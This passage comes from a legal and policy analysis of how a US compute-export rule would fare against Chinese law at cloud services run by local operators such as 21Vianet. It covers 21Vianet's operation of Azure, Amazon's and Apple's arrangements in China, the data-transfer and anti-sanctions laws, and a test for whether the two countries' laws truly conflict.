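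21Vianet also cuts customers off. The operator of a public website must register it with the telecom authorities and then, within 30 days of launch, with the local police. If a customer misses the police deadline, 21Vianet may suspend its access. According to *General Inquiries*, 21Vianet's customer FAQ, when an enterprise customer fails to pay, the subscription and the services running under it stop, and 21Vianet's staff restart them by hand after payment. The data stays in place for 90 days. A US refusal order would need these same steps, and the people who can take them work for 21Vianet.

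Capacity limits would be even more useful for a threshold such as 12,000,000 TPP. Azure in China gives each customer a quota, and a customer that wants more must file a support request at least three working days ahead. An operator could check the customer again before releasing the machines. 21Vianet also produces daily usage figures and monthly reports grouped by service and specification. It could use these to estimate how much computing power a customer has rented, although a monthly total would not show how many chips ran at once.

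Examiners authorized by China's Ministry of Public Security have already assessed the service. Microsoft reports that they rated it Level 3 under China's system for grading network security. The grade covers protection against attack and not who the customers are, but it shows that the host state has a working channel for examining the service. The United States has no equivalent, and the nearest substitute is the independent audits that 21Vianet offers its customers. Such audits test security controls but don't check tenants against a US list.

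### What Microsoft can still see and do

Microsoft's *Intune operated by 21Vianet in China*, which covers a device-management product built on Azure, states that Microsoft "doesn't operate the service itself". The playbook adds that Microsoft has no access to customer data that 21Vianet hosts in mainland China. The technical separation supports this, since Azure in China is physically separate from the global service and has its own portal and user directory. A global account does not work there, and closing one would not affect a Chinese account.

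"Customer data" in such statements normally means the files and programs that customers store, but Microsoft can learn other things through technical support. A customer with an enterprise support plan can file a ticket through Microsoft's Services Hub, and according to the playbook, a senior engineer "from the technology licensor" (Microsoft) will then make contact. Microsoft's staff may therefore know that a particular company is a customer and what it is having trouble with, and an engineer helping with a large GPU cluster would probably learn its size. This weakens any claim that Microsoft knows nothing about these customers, though it gives Microsoft far less than a customer list, since many customers have no such plan and those that do may never file a relevant ticket.

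Microsoft also has a role in the Azure China Marketplace, where other companies offer software to run on the service. As "a supplier designated by 21Vianet", it runs the portal where publishers submit their products, and each publisher must sign a separate agreement with Microsoft Corporation in the United States. Microsoft can probably keep a sanctioned publisher out at this stage. 21Vianet can remove an offer for any reason, but customers who have already set up the software may keep using it after an ordinary removal. Microsoft's role in the marketplace does not give it control over who rents processors.

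Updates probably matter more than either. Microsoft publishes a list of features that the Chinese service lacks and says it aims to match the global service, which requires Microsoft to keep supplying software. A supplier could in principle use updates to add a customer-screening tool or a limit on cluster size, or could stop supplying updates.

Microsoft has been cutting its own cloud staff in China. The Next Web's *Microsoft cuts hundreds of Azure jobs in China*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the June 2026 cuts affected 200 to 400 jobs in Beijing and Shanghai and that some employees could move to Canada. These employees may have worked on the global product rather than 21Vianet's service. If any did support that service, their departure leaves Microsoft with less first-hand knowledge of the site and fewer employees whom Chinese authorities could pressure.

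The two companies' public documents leave several points open, and a regulator would have to ask about them or see the license itself:

- whether Microsoft's engineers can log in to the Chinese systems remotely, and whether someone at 21Vianet must approve each session;
- who tests and installs updates, and whether 21Vianet can refuse one;
- who holds the keys for data that customers have not encrypted themselves;
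- whether logs or capacity figures leave China;
- whether 21Vianet checks customers against US lists, and what Microsoft may do if it does not;
- how much notice Microsoft must give to end the license, and whether a change in US law is enough reason.

Little can be inferred from one product about another, and logs are an example. Microsoft says that the data that stays in China for Dynamics 365, business software that 21Vianet also operates, includes telemetry (automatic reports on how a system is running). Azure may work the same way, but that statement does not cover it.

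Huawei would make a good test case. Microsoft's 2018 announcement listed Huawei among the Chinese service's customers and partners, and as a user of Office 365 there. In May 2019 BIS put Huawei on the Entity List. 21Vianet might lawfully have kept the account open under the agency's 2014 opinion on cloud software. The service documents do not show whether it did, or whether Microsoft asked it to do otherwise.

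### Which AI chips the service offers

Azure in China offers much weaker accelerators than Microsoft's global service. Microsoft's *Virtual machine sizes overview* (2026), dated March 30, lists machines with Nvidia's V100, T4 and A10 chips for the Chinese service. It includes no H100 series, and it omits the ND family, which Microsoft uses elsewhere for large-scale training.

Microsoft gives customers with aging V100 machines different replacement advice in China. Globally, it recommends H100 machines. In its Chinese documentation, it recommends the A10, which it describes as suitable for graphics and small AI workloads, and the T4 for cases where speed matters less. The V100 dates from 2017. Most Azure regions were due to retire it in September 2025, but the China North 3 region is keeping it until June 30, 2027.

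It is unclear whether customers can get the A100, a stronger chip from 2020. The March overview links to an A100 series, but Microsoft's description of the same family includes only V100 and T4 machines. The link may be left over from the global documentation. Someone with a Chinese account could check more reliably with Azure's command-line tool, which can list the machine sizes available in each region.

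| Chip | Approximate 16-bit operations per second, in trillions | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 TPP | Offered by Azure in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T4 | 65 | 1,040 | 11,539 | Yes |
| V100 | 125 | 2,000 | 6,001 | Yes, until June 2027 in China North 3 |
| A10 | 125 | 2,000 | 6,001 | Yes |
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2,404 | Unclear |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 758 | Not listed |

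Since 2023, BIS's main threshold for advanced chips has been a TPP of 4,800. The T4, V100 and A10 are far below it, and the A100 is just above. Judging by the published list, a US compute rule would therefore have little to control at Azure in China today. The list covers only what ordinary customers can order, and 21Vianet's other data centers may contain different chips. A compute rule would have more to control if 21Vianet bought H200s under the January 2026 rule.

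### Amazon's two operators

Amazon has a different local operator for each of its two mainland Chinese regions. Beijing Sinnet Technology runs the Beijing region, and Ningxia Western Cloud Data Technology (NWCD) runs the Ningxia region. Sinnet (2024) states in its privacy policy that it provides the service from data centers in China using technology from Amazon Connect Technology Services (Beijing) and its affiliates, which it calls "Technical Providers". As with Azure, the named technology supplier is a Chinese subsidiary of an American group.

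The Beijing arrangement became more local over time. In May 2017, according to Darrow, Amazon still described Sinnet as billing and managing customers on its behalf. That November, Amazon agreed to sell Sinnet the region's physical equipment for up to 2 billion yuan, about $300 million, but kept the intellectual property. Amazon said it was selling because Chinese law forbids foreign companies to own or operate certain technology for cloud services. After such a sale, the American firm can no longer remove the servers, and the United States has to base any claim over them on their American chips or on the software license.

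Lydia Leong, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Darrow that the Microsoft and Amazon arrangements both met the Chinese requirements. The two arrangements are probably also similar from the home state's side. A full comparison would need the technical services contracts, which would show whether one American company has kept more control over administrator accounts than the other.

### Apple's transfer to Guizhou

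In February 2018 Apple handed the operation of mainland Chinese iCloud accounts to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD), a company owned by the government of Guizhou province. iCloud stores customers' photos, messages and device backups and does not rent out AI chips, but the case is useful because reporters have described where the encryption keys are and how the arrangement dealt with a US law.

Reuters reported that month that Apple would keep the keys to those accounts in China for the first time. While the keys were in the United States, Chinese authorities had to go through the US legal system to get the contents of an account. Apple told Reuters that it alone, not GCBD, would control the keys.

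Nicas, Zhong and Wakabayashi gave a fuller account in *Censorship, Surveillance and Profits* (2021), a New York Times investigation that used internal Apple documents. Apple had planned to protect the encryption keys with specialized devices from the French company Thales, but China did not approve them, so Apple built its own. The keys ended up in the same Chinese data centers as the data. Apple disputed that this had weakened security. Either way, Apple designed and managed the key system, while people working for a state-owned company had physical control of the building.

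The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 US law, generally stops US providers from giving the contents of customers' communications directly to a foreign government. According to the same investigation, Apple dealt with this limit by making GCBD, which is not an American company, the legal owner of its Chinese customers' iCloud data. The customers agreed to this in new terms, and Chinese authorities could then send their demands to GCBD.

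According to Apple's own figures, the company gave Chinese authorities no iCloud contents and contested 42 requests in the three years before China's Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017. In the three years after, it provided contents in nine cases and contested three. These figures do not show how much of the change came from the new structure and how much from the new law, and they may not include what GCBD disclosed by itself.

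### Whether a local operator removes the conflict

The argument for using a licensed local operator is that each company has only one government to obey. 21Vianet follows Chinese law and Microsoft follows American law, so neither has to break one country's law to comply with the other's. In 2018, Microsoft called the model an effective way to operate international cloud services legally in China. The argument mostly holds for Microsoft. If Washington tells it to close a Chinese account, Microsoft can reply that it has no contract with the customer and that its staff have no access.

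The protection has limits even for Microsoft. US export regulations forbid anyone to service a controlled item knowing that it was supplied in violation of the rules. If a support engineer learned that a cluster contained smuggled H100s and kept helping, Microsoft could be liable no matter who ran the site. The separation protects Microsoft best when it knows very little, but a company that deliberately avoids learning the facts can be treated as knowing them under the rule on willful avoidance.

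The conflict may have moved from Microsoft to 21Vianet. If 21Vianet ran controlled chips, the November 2026 rule could apply to it directly, and it would face the conflicting demands from both governments that the structure spares Microsoft. But a Chinese operator has much more to fear from Beijing than from Washington. The United States has some leverage over the 21Vianet group, which has filed reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, though a duty to inform investors is very different from a duty to screen tenants.

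The home state loses most, as Apple's case shows. The US rule remained in force and Apple could comply with it, but another company could now make the disclosures the rule was meant to prevent. A compute rule could fail in the same way at Site B. Microsoft would obey every order it could, but nobody inside the data center would be checking customers or keeping records for BIS.

Defenders of the model can answer that Microsoft still has influence over 21Vianet. 21Vianet sells a product it did not design, and without Microsoft's updates the service would fall behind its competitors and accumulate unpatched security flaws. Microsoft could make customer screening a condition of the license, ask for audits, and threaten to end the agreement if 21Vianet refused. The US government could push Microsoft to do so by restricting exports of the software.

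This leverage is real, but it is poorly suited to a dispute over one tenant. Ending the license would hurt every customer of the service, so the threat would be hard to believe. Microsoft's 2018 list of customers included Haier, Lenovo and BYD as well as foreign firms. Ending the license would also take effect slowly. The machines are in China and already have the software, so 21Vianet could probably keep them running for months without help, which is long enough to finish most training runs. A promise to screen customers would be only as reliable as Microsoft's ability to verify it, which depends on the unanswered questions about remote access and audits.

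New chips probably give the United States more leverage than software does. The chips in 21Vianet's published range are several generations old, and its V100s are due to be retired in 2027. To get H200s, it must accept the January rule's KYC condition before delivery, while the exporter can still refuse to ship. That leverage weakens once the chips are installed, and the United States has none of it over an operator content with Chinese accelerators. It also depends on Chinese law allowing 21Vianet to describe its customers to a foreign exporter.

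## Read the Chinese laws that compel, forbid and punish

Chinese law allows, and sometimes requires, a cloud operator to check its customers. But Chinese authorities can forbid the operator from sending a customer's records to a foreign government or refusing a customer on that government's orders. They can also demand the same records for themselves.

The relevant texts differ in rank. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, passes laws. The State Council, the cabinet, issues regulations by numbered decree, and ministries issue rules, which rank lowest. Provisions about activity "within" China normally cover only the mainland, according to a translator's note in *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), an English translation from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Under such provisions, a file sent from Beijing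 to Hong Kong has therefore left the country.

| Act | What Chinese law requires | What Chinese law restricts or may forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Check the customer | Real identities for certain network services (Cybersecurity Law, Art. 26) | Foreign collection of supply-chain information (Decree 834, Art. 13) |
| Refuse or stop service | Refusal of users who withhold their identity (Cybersecurity Law, Art. 26) | Refusals that carry out certain foreign measures (Blocking Rules, Arts. 7 and 9; Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, Art. 12; Decree 835, Arts. 6 and 13) |
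| Record and report | Network logs for at least six months, and data for the police and state security (Cybersecurity Law, Arts. 23 and 30; Data Security Law, Art. 35) | Unapproved disclosure to foreign judicial or enforcement bodies (Data Security Law, Art. 36; Personal Information Protection Law, Art. 41) |
| Admit inspectors | Cooperation with Chinese inspections (Cybersecurity Law, Art. 51; Decree 835, Art. 12) | Help with an inspection under a foreign measure that China has identified as improper (Decree 835, Art. 6) |

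### Duties to help the police and state security

The Cybersecurity Law applies to network operators, a term that includes anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services over one, so it covers cloud operators. The current version took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*, the amendments mostly changed the penalties and kept operators' duties the same. They also renumbered articles, so the duty to assist, which older commentary calls Article 28, is now Article 30.

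Article 30 requires operators to give "technical support and assistance" to the police and state security agencies when those agencies are lawfully protecting national security or investigating crimes. It does not list what that support includes, but for a cloud operator it could mean identifying an account holder, copying stored files or explaining a log. Article 51 also requires operators to cooperate with lawful inspections by the internet regulator and other departments.

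Article 35 of the Data Security Law of 2021 lets the police and state security obtain data for national security or criminal investigations after "strict" approval procedures, and the holder of the data must cooperate. Article 48 sets a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, or roughly $7,000 to $74,000, for refusing. A large company could easily pay that, but it also depends on the same state for its operating permits.

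The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, contains similar duties. People and organizations must truthfully provide evidence to state security officers investigating espionage (Article 32), and internet service providers must give the officers necessary support (Article 41). The definition of espionage in Article 4 may matter more to a cloud operator's employees, because it covers illegally providing foreign organizations with state secrets or other data "relating to national security and interests". An employee who sends an American exporter a customer list that includes a defense supplier could therefore be at personal risk, regardless of the companies' contract.

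None of these duties prevents an operator from also checking customers to comply with a foreign rule. Article 26 of the Cybersecurity Law requires operators to refuse users who withhold their real identity, although it lists network access, domain names, telephone service, publishing and messaging, and does not name rented computing. A real-name check will not reveal the customer's ultimate parent, so the operator would have to ask for more. Article 43 limits the personal information it can ask for to what is related to the service. An operator could probably justify asking who controls a company that wants 800 accelerators, but it would be harder to justify asking for the passport details of every engineer with an account.

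### Two readings of the National Intelligence Law

Foreign governments often cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017 when they warn against relying on Chinese technology companies. Article 7 obliges all organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request this help.

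Some readers think these articles create a general duty to do what the agencies ask. The duty covers every organization, doesn't limit the kinds of help the agencies can request, and doesn't require a judge to issue a warrant. Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs lawful intelligence work can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted if the conduct is a crime. Article 10 allows the agencies to work abroad, so a Chinese provider's staff in Malaysia might also have to help.

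Others argue from the words "in accordance with law" that an agency needs a separate legal basis for each demand, such as the approval procedure in the Data Security Law, and that Article 7 alone does not entitle it to a customer's files. Other provisions of the statute support this reading. Article 8 requires intelligence work to protect the lawful rights of individuals and organizations, Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers, and Article 27 allows people to file complaints. In 2018, lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun made a similar argument to the US Federal Communications Commission on Huawei's behalf. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that formal limits are little guide to what a company can refuse if it has no effective way to resist the state.

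The text better supports the narrower reading, though "in accordance with law" is a stock phrase in Chinese statutes and may not carry much weight. Clarke's objection is harder to answer, because a right to complain about an intelligence officer is little help to a company whose license depends on the same government.

Much of this dispute matters little for a compute rule, because the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law already give the police and state security access to an operator's data in an investigation. The duty of secrecy could matter more. Suppose an intelligence agency rented accelerators at Site B through a front company and the operator's managers knew. On either reading, Article 7 would oblige them to conceal it. The January 2026 rule requires the recipient's customer checks to prevent remote access by military-intelligence users, but a US exporter could not then rely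 on the managers' assurance that there was none.

### Which records may leave China

Article 36 of the 2021 Data Security Law forbids organizations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or enforcement body without approval from the competent Chinese authority. The law defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, and makes no exception for ordinary business papers or facts in a public register. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, contains the same prohibition for personal information, which means information about an identified or identifiable person.

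Article 13 of State Council Decree 834, dated March 31, 2026, limits how foreign organizations in China may investigate supply chains or gather information about them, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026). The firm warns that even standard due-diligence questionnaires and site visits may attract scrutiny. Under Article 15, the authorities can investigate conduct that threatens to damage supply chains before any damage occurs. Possible consequences include limits on trade and investment, and travel bans for individuals.

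Three records show how differently these provisions apply.

| Record | Data Security Law, Art. 36 | Personal Information Protection Law, Art. 41 | Decree 834, Art. 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer list | Covered if stored in China | Covers the names and contact details of individuals, but not company names alone | Possibly, if a foreign company compiles the list to find out where chips or computing power go |
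| Usage log | Covered if stored in China | Covered where an account name or address can identify a person | Unlikely for the operator's own billing, possible if a foreign company collects the log to screen customers |
| Ownership record | Covered if stored in China, even if copied from a public register | Covers individual shareholders and directors | The most exposed, because tracing owners resembles ordinary supply-chain due diligence |

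The entries for Decree 834 are the least certain because the decree's main terms have no official definition. An operator that asks its own customers who owns them is doing what banks and sellers do every day. If an American chip company sends staff to interview those customers, that looks much more like the activity Article 13 restricts.

Where a record is stored also affects whether Article 36 applies. At Site A, the US provider's Malaysian office collects the Chinese customer's ownership papers and keeps them in Malaysia. If the office passes them to BIS, Article 36 does not seem to apply, because the data is not stored in China. If the provider's sales team in Shanghai collected the papers and kept the only copy on a server there, the provider would need approval to send them to BIS. A provider that wants to be able to report on Chinese customers therefore has a strong reason to sign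 them up and keep their files outside China.

Other limits apply even when no foreign authority is involved. Article 42 of the Cybersecurity Law requires operators to keep user information confidential, and Article 44 generally requires a person's consent before an operator shares their information. Article 39 also requires operators of "critical information infrastructure", which can include public information services, to keep personal information and "important data" in China. To send either abroad, they need a business reason and a security assessment. A list of the Chinese companies that rent the most AI chips could well be important data. If so, such an operator would need the assessment before sending the list to a private exporter.

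The penalties for unapproved disclosure are higher than those for refusing to help Chinese police. Article 48 of the Data Security Law sets a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan for disclosing data without the approval Article 36 requires. If the consequences are serious, the fine can reach 5 million yuan, and the company can lose its business license. Serious violations of the Personal Information Protection Law can bring fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover.

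### Whether a report to BIS counts

Neither Article 36 nor Article 41 defines a "foreign judicial or enforcement body", and BIS is hard to classify. It decides on export licenses, which is ordinary administration, but it also has an enforcement office whose agents investigate crimes. The Chinese word *zhifa*, translated as "enforcement" or "law enforcement", is broader than the English suggests because it commonly includes the work of administrative regulators.

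A formal demand from BIS's enforcement office for an operator's customer records would almost certainly count. If the demand were part of a criminal case, China's 2018 law on international criminal judicial assistance would also require official approval.

It is less clear whether Article 36 covers license applications. The article begins by describing how Chinese authorities handle foreign bodies' requests for data, so one can argue that the prohibition that follows applies only to responses to such requests. An exporter that wants to sell chips applies for a license voluntarily. Under the January rule, the operator's list of remote users also reaches BIS only through the exporter, a private company.

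Sending the list through the exporter gives the operator little protection, because the operator knows where the list is going and a Chinese regulator could reasonably treat the exporter as a messenger. BIS could also use a false certification as evidence of a violation, which makes the report look more like enforcement. A cautious operator would ask for approval before sending the list, which would give Beijing a chance to stop the sale.

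A less revealing report would reduce the risk. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) advises companies to avoid very broad requests to Chinese business partners and to keep raw data in China where possible. An operator could certify that it had checked every customer and found no barred party. This would keep the names in China but would not satisfy the January rule, which requires the list itself.

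### Blocking law before April 2026

In January 2021, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issued the country's first general blocking law, *阻断外国法律与措施不当域外适用办法*, usually called the Blocking Rules in English. It draws on the European Union's blocking statute. Under Article 5, Chinese people and companies must tell MOFCOM within 30 days if a foreign law restricts their normal business with a third country. A group of agencies led by MOFCOM then decides whether the restriction is improper. If it is, MOFCOM can issue an order forbidding anyone to recognize, enforce or observe it.

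Article 2 limits the rules to foreign measures that improperly restrict Chinese persons' normal business with a third country or its nationals. A US rule that stops a Malaysian company from renting chips to a customer in Shenzhen fits that description, but one that stops a Chinese operator from serving a Chinese customer fits it poorly because no third country is involved.

The article may apply more broadly than it seems to. In a study of the rules' scope, *《阻断外国法律与措施不当域外适用办法》的属事适用范围*, Liao (2021) concludes that the wording covers secondary sanctions, which penalize foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned party. Liao thinks the wording also covers primary sanctions, which a state places on its own people, when they have the same effect in practice. But Liao finds that this result differs from what the drafters intended and says interpreters must also consider the rules' purpose.

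The consequences of breaking a MOFCOM order depend on who breaks it. Article 13 provides for warnings, correction orders and fines, but only against Chinese citizens and organizations. Microsoft (China) would therefore be exposed to these penalties, but not its American parent. Article 9 allows injured Chinese companies to sue any party, Chinese or foreign, that obeyed the foreign measure. A Chinese company can apply for an exemption from the order, and MOFCOM must decide within 30 days of accepting the application. The government may support a Chinese company that suffers heavy losses from obeying the order.

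The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, adopted in June 2021, applies even without such an order. Article 12 forbids any organization or individual to carry out, or help carry out, a foreign state's "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens or organizations, and the victim can sue. Export controls can count as such measures. A Shanghai court awarded damages against a Singaporean carrier that had cited US export controls when it refused to ship a Chinese manufacturer's goods, according to Morrison Foerster's *China's Court Takes Expansive View in Applying the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* (2026). A cloud provider that refuses a Chinese customer could therefore face a claim even if Beijing has never issued an order about the compute rule.

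Articles 4 and 5 of the law (NPC Standing Committee, *中华人民共和国反外国制裁法*, 2021) also allow the government to place on a countermeasures list any person or organization that takes part, directly or indirectly, in making or carrying out the foreign measures. Relatives of listed individuals and senior managers of listed organizations can face countermeasures too.

The State Council's implementing regulations of March 2025, *实施《中华人民共和国反外国制裁法》的规定*, extended this system. Article 3 allows the government to list foreign organizations that "implement, assist or support" acts harmful to China's sovereignty, security or development interests. Article 7 specifies that the assets open to seizure or freezing include intellectual property, shares and unpaid bills. An American cloud company with a licensed local operator may have few machines in China, but it has patents there and is owed license fees.

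In August 2026, Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026) reported that MOFCOM had added an American compliance-testing company to the list, along with six US entities accused of supporting US sanctions over Xinjiang. An auditor that inspected Chinese data centers for a US compute rule could face similar treatment.

Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law forbids suppliers of network products and services to end security maintenance before the period set by the rules or the contract expires. If the US government told a software licensor to stop supplying security updates to its operator in China, the licensor could break this article by complying. Article 62 caps the company's fine at 500,000 yuan, so Article 24 is more useful as grounds for a claim than as a deterrent.

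### Decree 835, from identification to punishment

Premier Li Qiang signed Decree 835 on April 7, 2026, and it took effect when the government published it on April 13. It covers foreign states' "improper extraterritorial jurisdiction", meaning attempts to regulate conduct outside their borders in ways that China considers unlawful. Translations and summaries differ on details. For example, Morgan Lewis cites Article 12 for criminal liability, but the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on "Malicious Entities"* and the Japanese translation in CISTEC's *『中国反外国不当域外管轄条例』の公布・施行* (2026) both have inspections in Article 12 and criminal liability in Article 18.

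The process begins with identification under Article 6, and anyone can propose a foreign measure for the Ministry of Justice to examine. The ministry, working with other agencies, considers whether the measure violates international law, whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection to the conduct it regulates, and whether the measure harms China or its citizens and organizations. It may also weigh "other factors". For a US compute rule, Washington would cite the chips' American origin as the appropriate connection, and Beijing could answer that a chip's origin does not entitle the United States to choose the customers of a data center in China.

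If the ministry finds a measure improper, it may announce this publicly. No organization or individual may then carry out the measure or help carry it out. Squire Patton Boggs treats identifying a measure as improper as a precondition for every other tool in the decree. That is the most natural reading, although Article 6 states the ban in a separate sentence and does not expressly make it depend on an announcement.

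The ministry has used this step against foreign demands for information. On May 15, 2026, it identified the European Union's foreign-subsidy investigation of Nuctech, a maker of security scanners, as improper. On August 19 it issued a second notice, about the EU's investigation of the online retailer JD.com. According to CMS's *State Council Decree 835*, the second notice leaves the EU free to continue its case and targets demands for extensive information about activities in China. The notice does not specify which demands are too extensive, so banks, suppliers and customers that receive a request have to decide that themselves.

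These notices are the closest precedents for a dispute over compute reporting. The European Commission was acting as an administrative regulator, as BIS would be, and it wanted business records from China. A US demand for the customer list of a Chinese data center would be at least as intrusive, because it would concern companies not under investigation.

Chinese citizens and organizations that "genuinely need" to carry out an identified measure can apply to the Ministry of Justice for permission. They must explain why and how far they need to comply. Unlike the Blocking Rules, the decree sets no deadline for an answer. A local operator or an American company's Chinese subsidiary could apply, but Article 6 doesn't let the parent company do so. CMS found no public example of an application.

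Officials can also investigate particular companies and give them orders. Under Article 12, they can inspect premises and copy documents when they suspect someone of carrying out an improper measure. Under Article 13, they can call the company in for an interview and tell it to correct its conduct. The Ministry of Justice can then issue a prohibition order requiring a named company or person to stop. The ministry's explanation, translated by CISTEC, describes the prohibition order as a tool for precise use. A MOFCOM order under the Blocking Rules, by contrast, addresses the public as a whole.

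Under Article 8, the government can also put foreign companies and individuals on a "malicious entity list" if they promote an improper measure or take part in carrying it out. This list is separate from the "Unreliable Entity List" that MOFCOM has run since 2020, though Geopolitechs uses that name for both. Listed parties can lose visas, have assets frozen, be fined, and face bans on trade or investment. The government can also forbid people in China to give them data or do business with them, which could end a cloud company's agreement with its local operator. It can extend these measures to organizations that a listed party controls or helped to establish or operate. Morgan Lewis thinks the word "promote" might cover lobbying for a foreign measure.

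Article 14 gives Chinese citizens and organizations a right to sue anyone who carries out an improper measure and harms their lawful interests. A court can order the defendant to stop and pay damages. At Site B, a customer that lost its machines because of an American compute rule could ask a court to restore the service. The court can enforce an order against the operator, so the operator might have to reconnect the customer while the operator's American licensor was still demanding a cutoff.

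Article 17 sets administrative penalties for those who refuse to carry out China's countermeasures, evade them, or violate a prohibition order. The penalties include fines of unspecified amounts, exclusion from government contracts, restrictions on trade and cross-border data, and limits on entering or leaving China. A company that obeys an identified foreign measure before receiving a prohibition order would not fall under Article 17 for that reason alone. It could still receive a correction order, lose a lawsuit or, if foreign, be placed on the malicious-entity list. Article 18 provides for prosecution when a violation is a crime, but Reed Smith notes that the decree creates no new offenses. According to CMS, there was no public record of a prohibition order or a malicious-entity listing by late August 2026.

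Article 4 of the decree also lets the government regulate conduct outside China that has an "appropriate connection" with China, a phrase the decree does not define. If the provider at Site A closed the Shenzhen customer's account from an office in Seattle, Beijing could find an appropriate connection because the customer is Chinese and would suffer the loss in China. Han Kun (2026), a Chinese law firm, reads the decree as applying to those who carry out improper measures "whether inside or outside China". In practice, the threat is serious only for a provider with staff, sales or a local partner in China.

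If China and another state both claim jurisdiction over the same conduct, Article 4 allows them to settle the matter through treaties, diplomacy or talks between agencies. It does not specify which state a company must obey in the meantime.

Article 19 of Decree 835 complicates the decree's use against a US compute rule, which is an export control. The article gives priority to other Chinese provisions on export control, data security and several other subjects where they differ from the decree. China's Export Control Law allows countermeasures against states that abuse export controls, but nothing in it obviously displaces the decree's ban on carrying out improper measures. Article 19 also leaves foreign restrictions on Chinese companies' trade with third countries to separate provisions, presumably the Blocking Rules. Beijing would therefore probably use the Blocking Rules for a Malaysian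 data center such as Site A, and Decree 835 for demands inside China such as those at Site B.

### The order of May 2, 2026

MOFCOM issued its first order under the Blocking Rules more than five years after adopting them. On April 24, 2026, the US Treasury had sanctioned Hengli Petrochemical (Dalian), one of China's largest private refiners, accusing it of buying billions of dollars' worth of Iranian oil. Hengli denied ever trading with Iran. The Treasury put it on the Specially Designated Nationals list, which freezes a company's US assets and bars Americans from dealing with it. Foreign banks and suppliers that keep doing significant business with a listed company risk US sanctions themselves.

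On May 2, MOFCOM ordered that US sanctions on Hengli and four other refiners "shall not be recognized, enforced or observed". The full translation in Geopolitechs' *China Uses Blocking Law for First Time to Counter U.S. Sanctions* (2026) shows that the order covers only sanctions imposed on these five companies over alleged Iranian oil trade, under two US executive orders and "other provisions". Because the alleged trade involves Iranian oil, Iran also serves as the third country that Article 2 requires.

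The order doesn't list who must follow it, but according to Debevoise, it binds all Chinese individuals and entities, including the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, as well as foreign nationals in China. A subsidiary must follow it even if its parent's worldwide policy requires compliance with US sanctions. If a foreign bank's Chinese subsidiary refused to process Hengli's payments because of the US list, MOFCOM could fine the subsidiary and Hengli could sue it. MOFCOM could not fine the parent company abroad, but Hengli could include the parent in the lawsuit.

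Debevoise describes MOFCOM's decision to use the Blocking Rules as measured, because Decree 835 was already in force and arguably reaches further abroad. A simpler explanation is Article 19 of the decree, since the dispute concerned trade with a third country.

Companies caught between the two governments had some ways to reduce the risk. Caixin Global (2026) listed separating parts of the business, applying for exemptions and going to court. Fortune (2026) mentioned payments in yuan, which US authorities find harder to see. Paying in yuan would not free a cloud operator from a license requirement that applies to the chips.

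Chinese officials themselves appear to have been cautious about lending to the refiners. Bloomberg Law's *China Asks Banks to Pause New Loans to US-Sanctioned Refiner* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people, that China's financial regulator had advised the largest banks to suspend new loans to the five refiners and review their dealings with them. The Edge Singapore reported that the regulator also told the banks not to call in existing loans. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, according to The Standard's *China asks banks to pause new loans to US sanctioned refiners*. The regulator apparently gave this advice before MOFCOM issued its order, so the report doesn't show how banks responded to the order or that Beijing reversed it.

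In June, Vice-Premier He Lifeng promised to add to China's legal defenses at a financial forum in Shanghai. *China vows new legal shield that could counter US sanctions* (Ma, 2026) described the promised measures as a possible protection for Chinese finance. In August, Hindustan Times' *This sprawling Chinese refinery is bankrolling Tehran* (2026) reported that Washington still considered Hengli a major importer of Iranian crude and that the company still denied any trade with Iran. MOFCOM's order could not lift the US sanctions, and a foreign bank with no business in China could still drop Hengli with little to fear from a Chinese court.

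## Test whether the two laws conflict

The two laws truly conflict when obeying one necessarily breaks the other. A provider that says foreign law keeps it from obeying a compute rule may mean that the law forbids the required act, or that the act would be slow or expensive, or would drive away a large customer. If the act is only expensive, the home state can reasonably insist on it, since the provider breaks no law by doing it.

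### Four questions to ask in order

1. Does the home state's duty bind this company?
2. Does host law forbid the exact act, or only make it costly?
3. Has the host state issued an order, or is there only a general law?
4. Can a permit, an exemption, the customer's consent or a different route satisfy both laws?

A provider can test for a conflict by comparing the two laws one act at a time, because a host state may forbid reporting a customer but allow checking one.

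Companies often do more than a rule requires, and the law doesn't oblige them to take those extra steps. At Site A, the provider needs no US license while its Chinese customer rents 600 H100s. If it closes the account anyway as a precaution, it can't claim that American law required the closure. *China Expands Legal Toolkit to Counter Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (Hui, Tso and colleagues, 2026) warns that under Decree 834 Chinese authorities could scrutinize a company that turns away Chinese partners because of its own supply-chain risk assessment. A company may also have a duty it can't perform, as when Washington tells Microsoft to close an account that only 21Vianet can close. The problem there is lack of control, so the test for conflicting laws doesn't apply.

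A cutoff can lead to delay, lost business and damages without host law forbidding it. For example, a customer whose machines are shut off may sue for breach of contract, and the provider may have to pay. But if a host-state judge orders the provider to reconnect the customer, host law does forbid the cutoff. This is true even if the fine for disobeying is small, so the size of the penalty doesn't matter at this stage.

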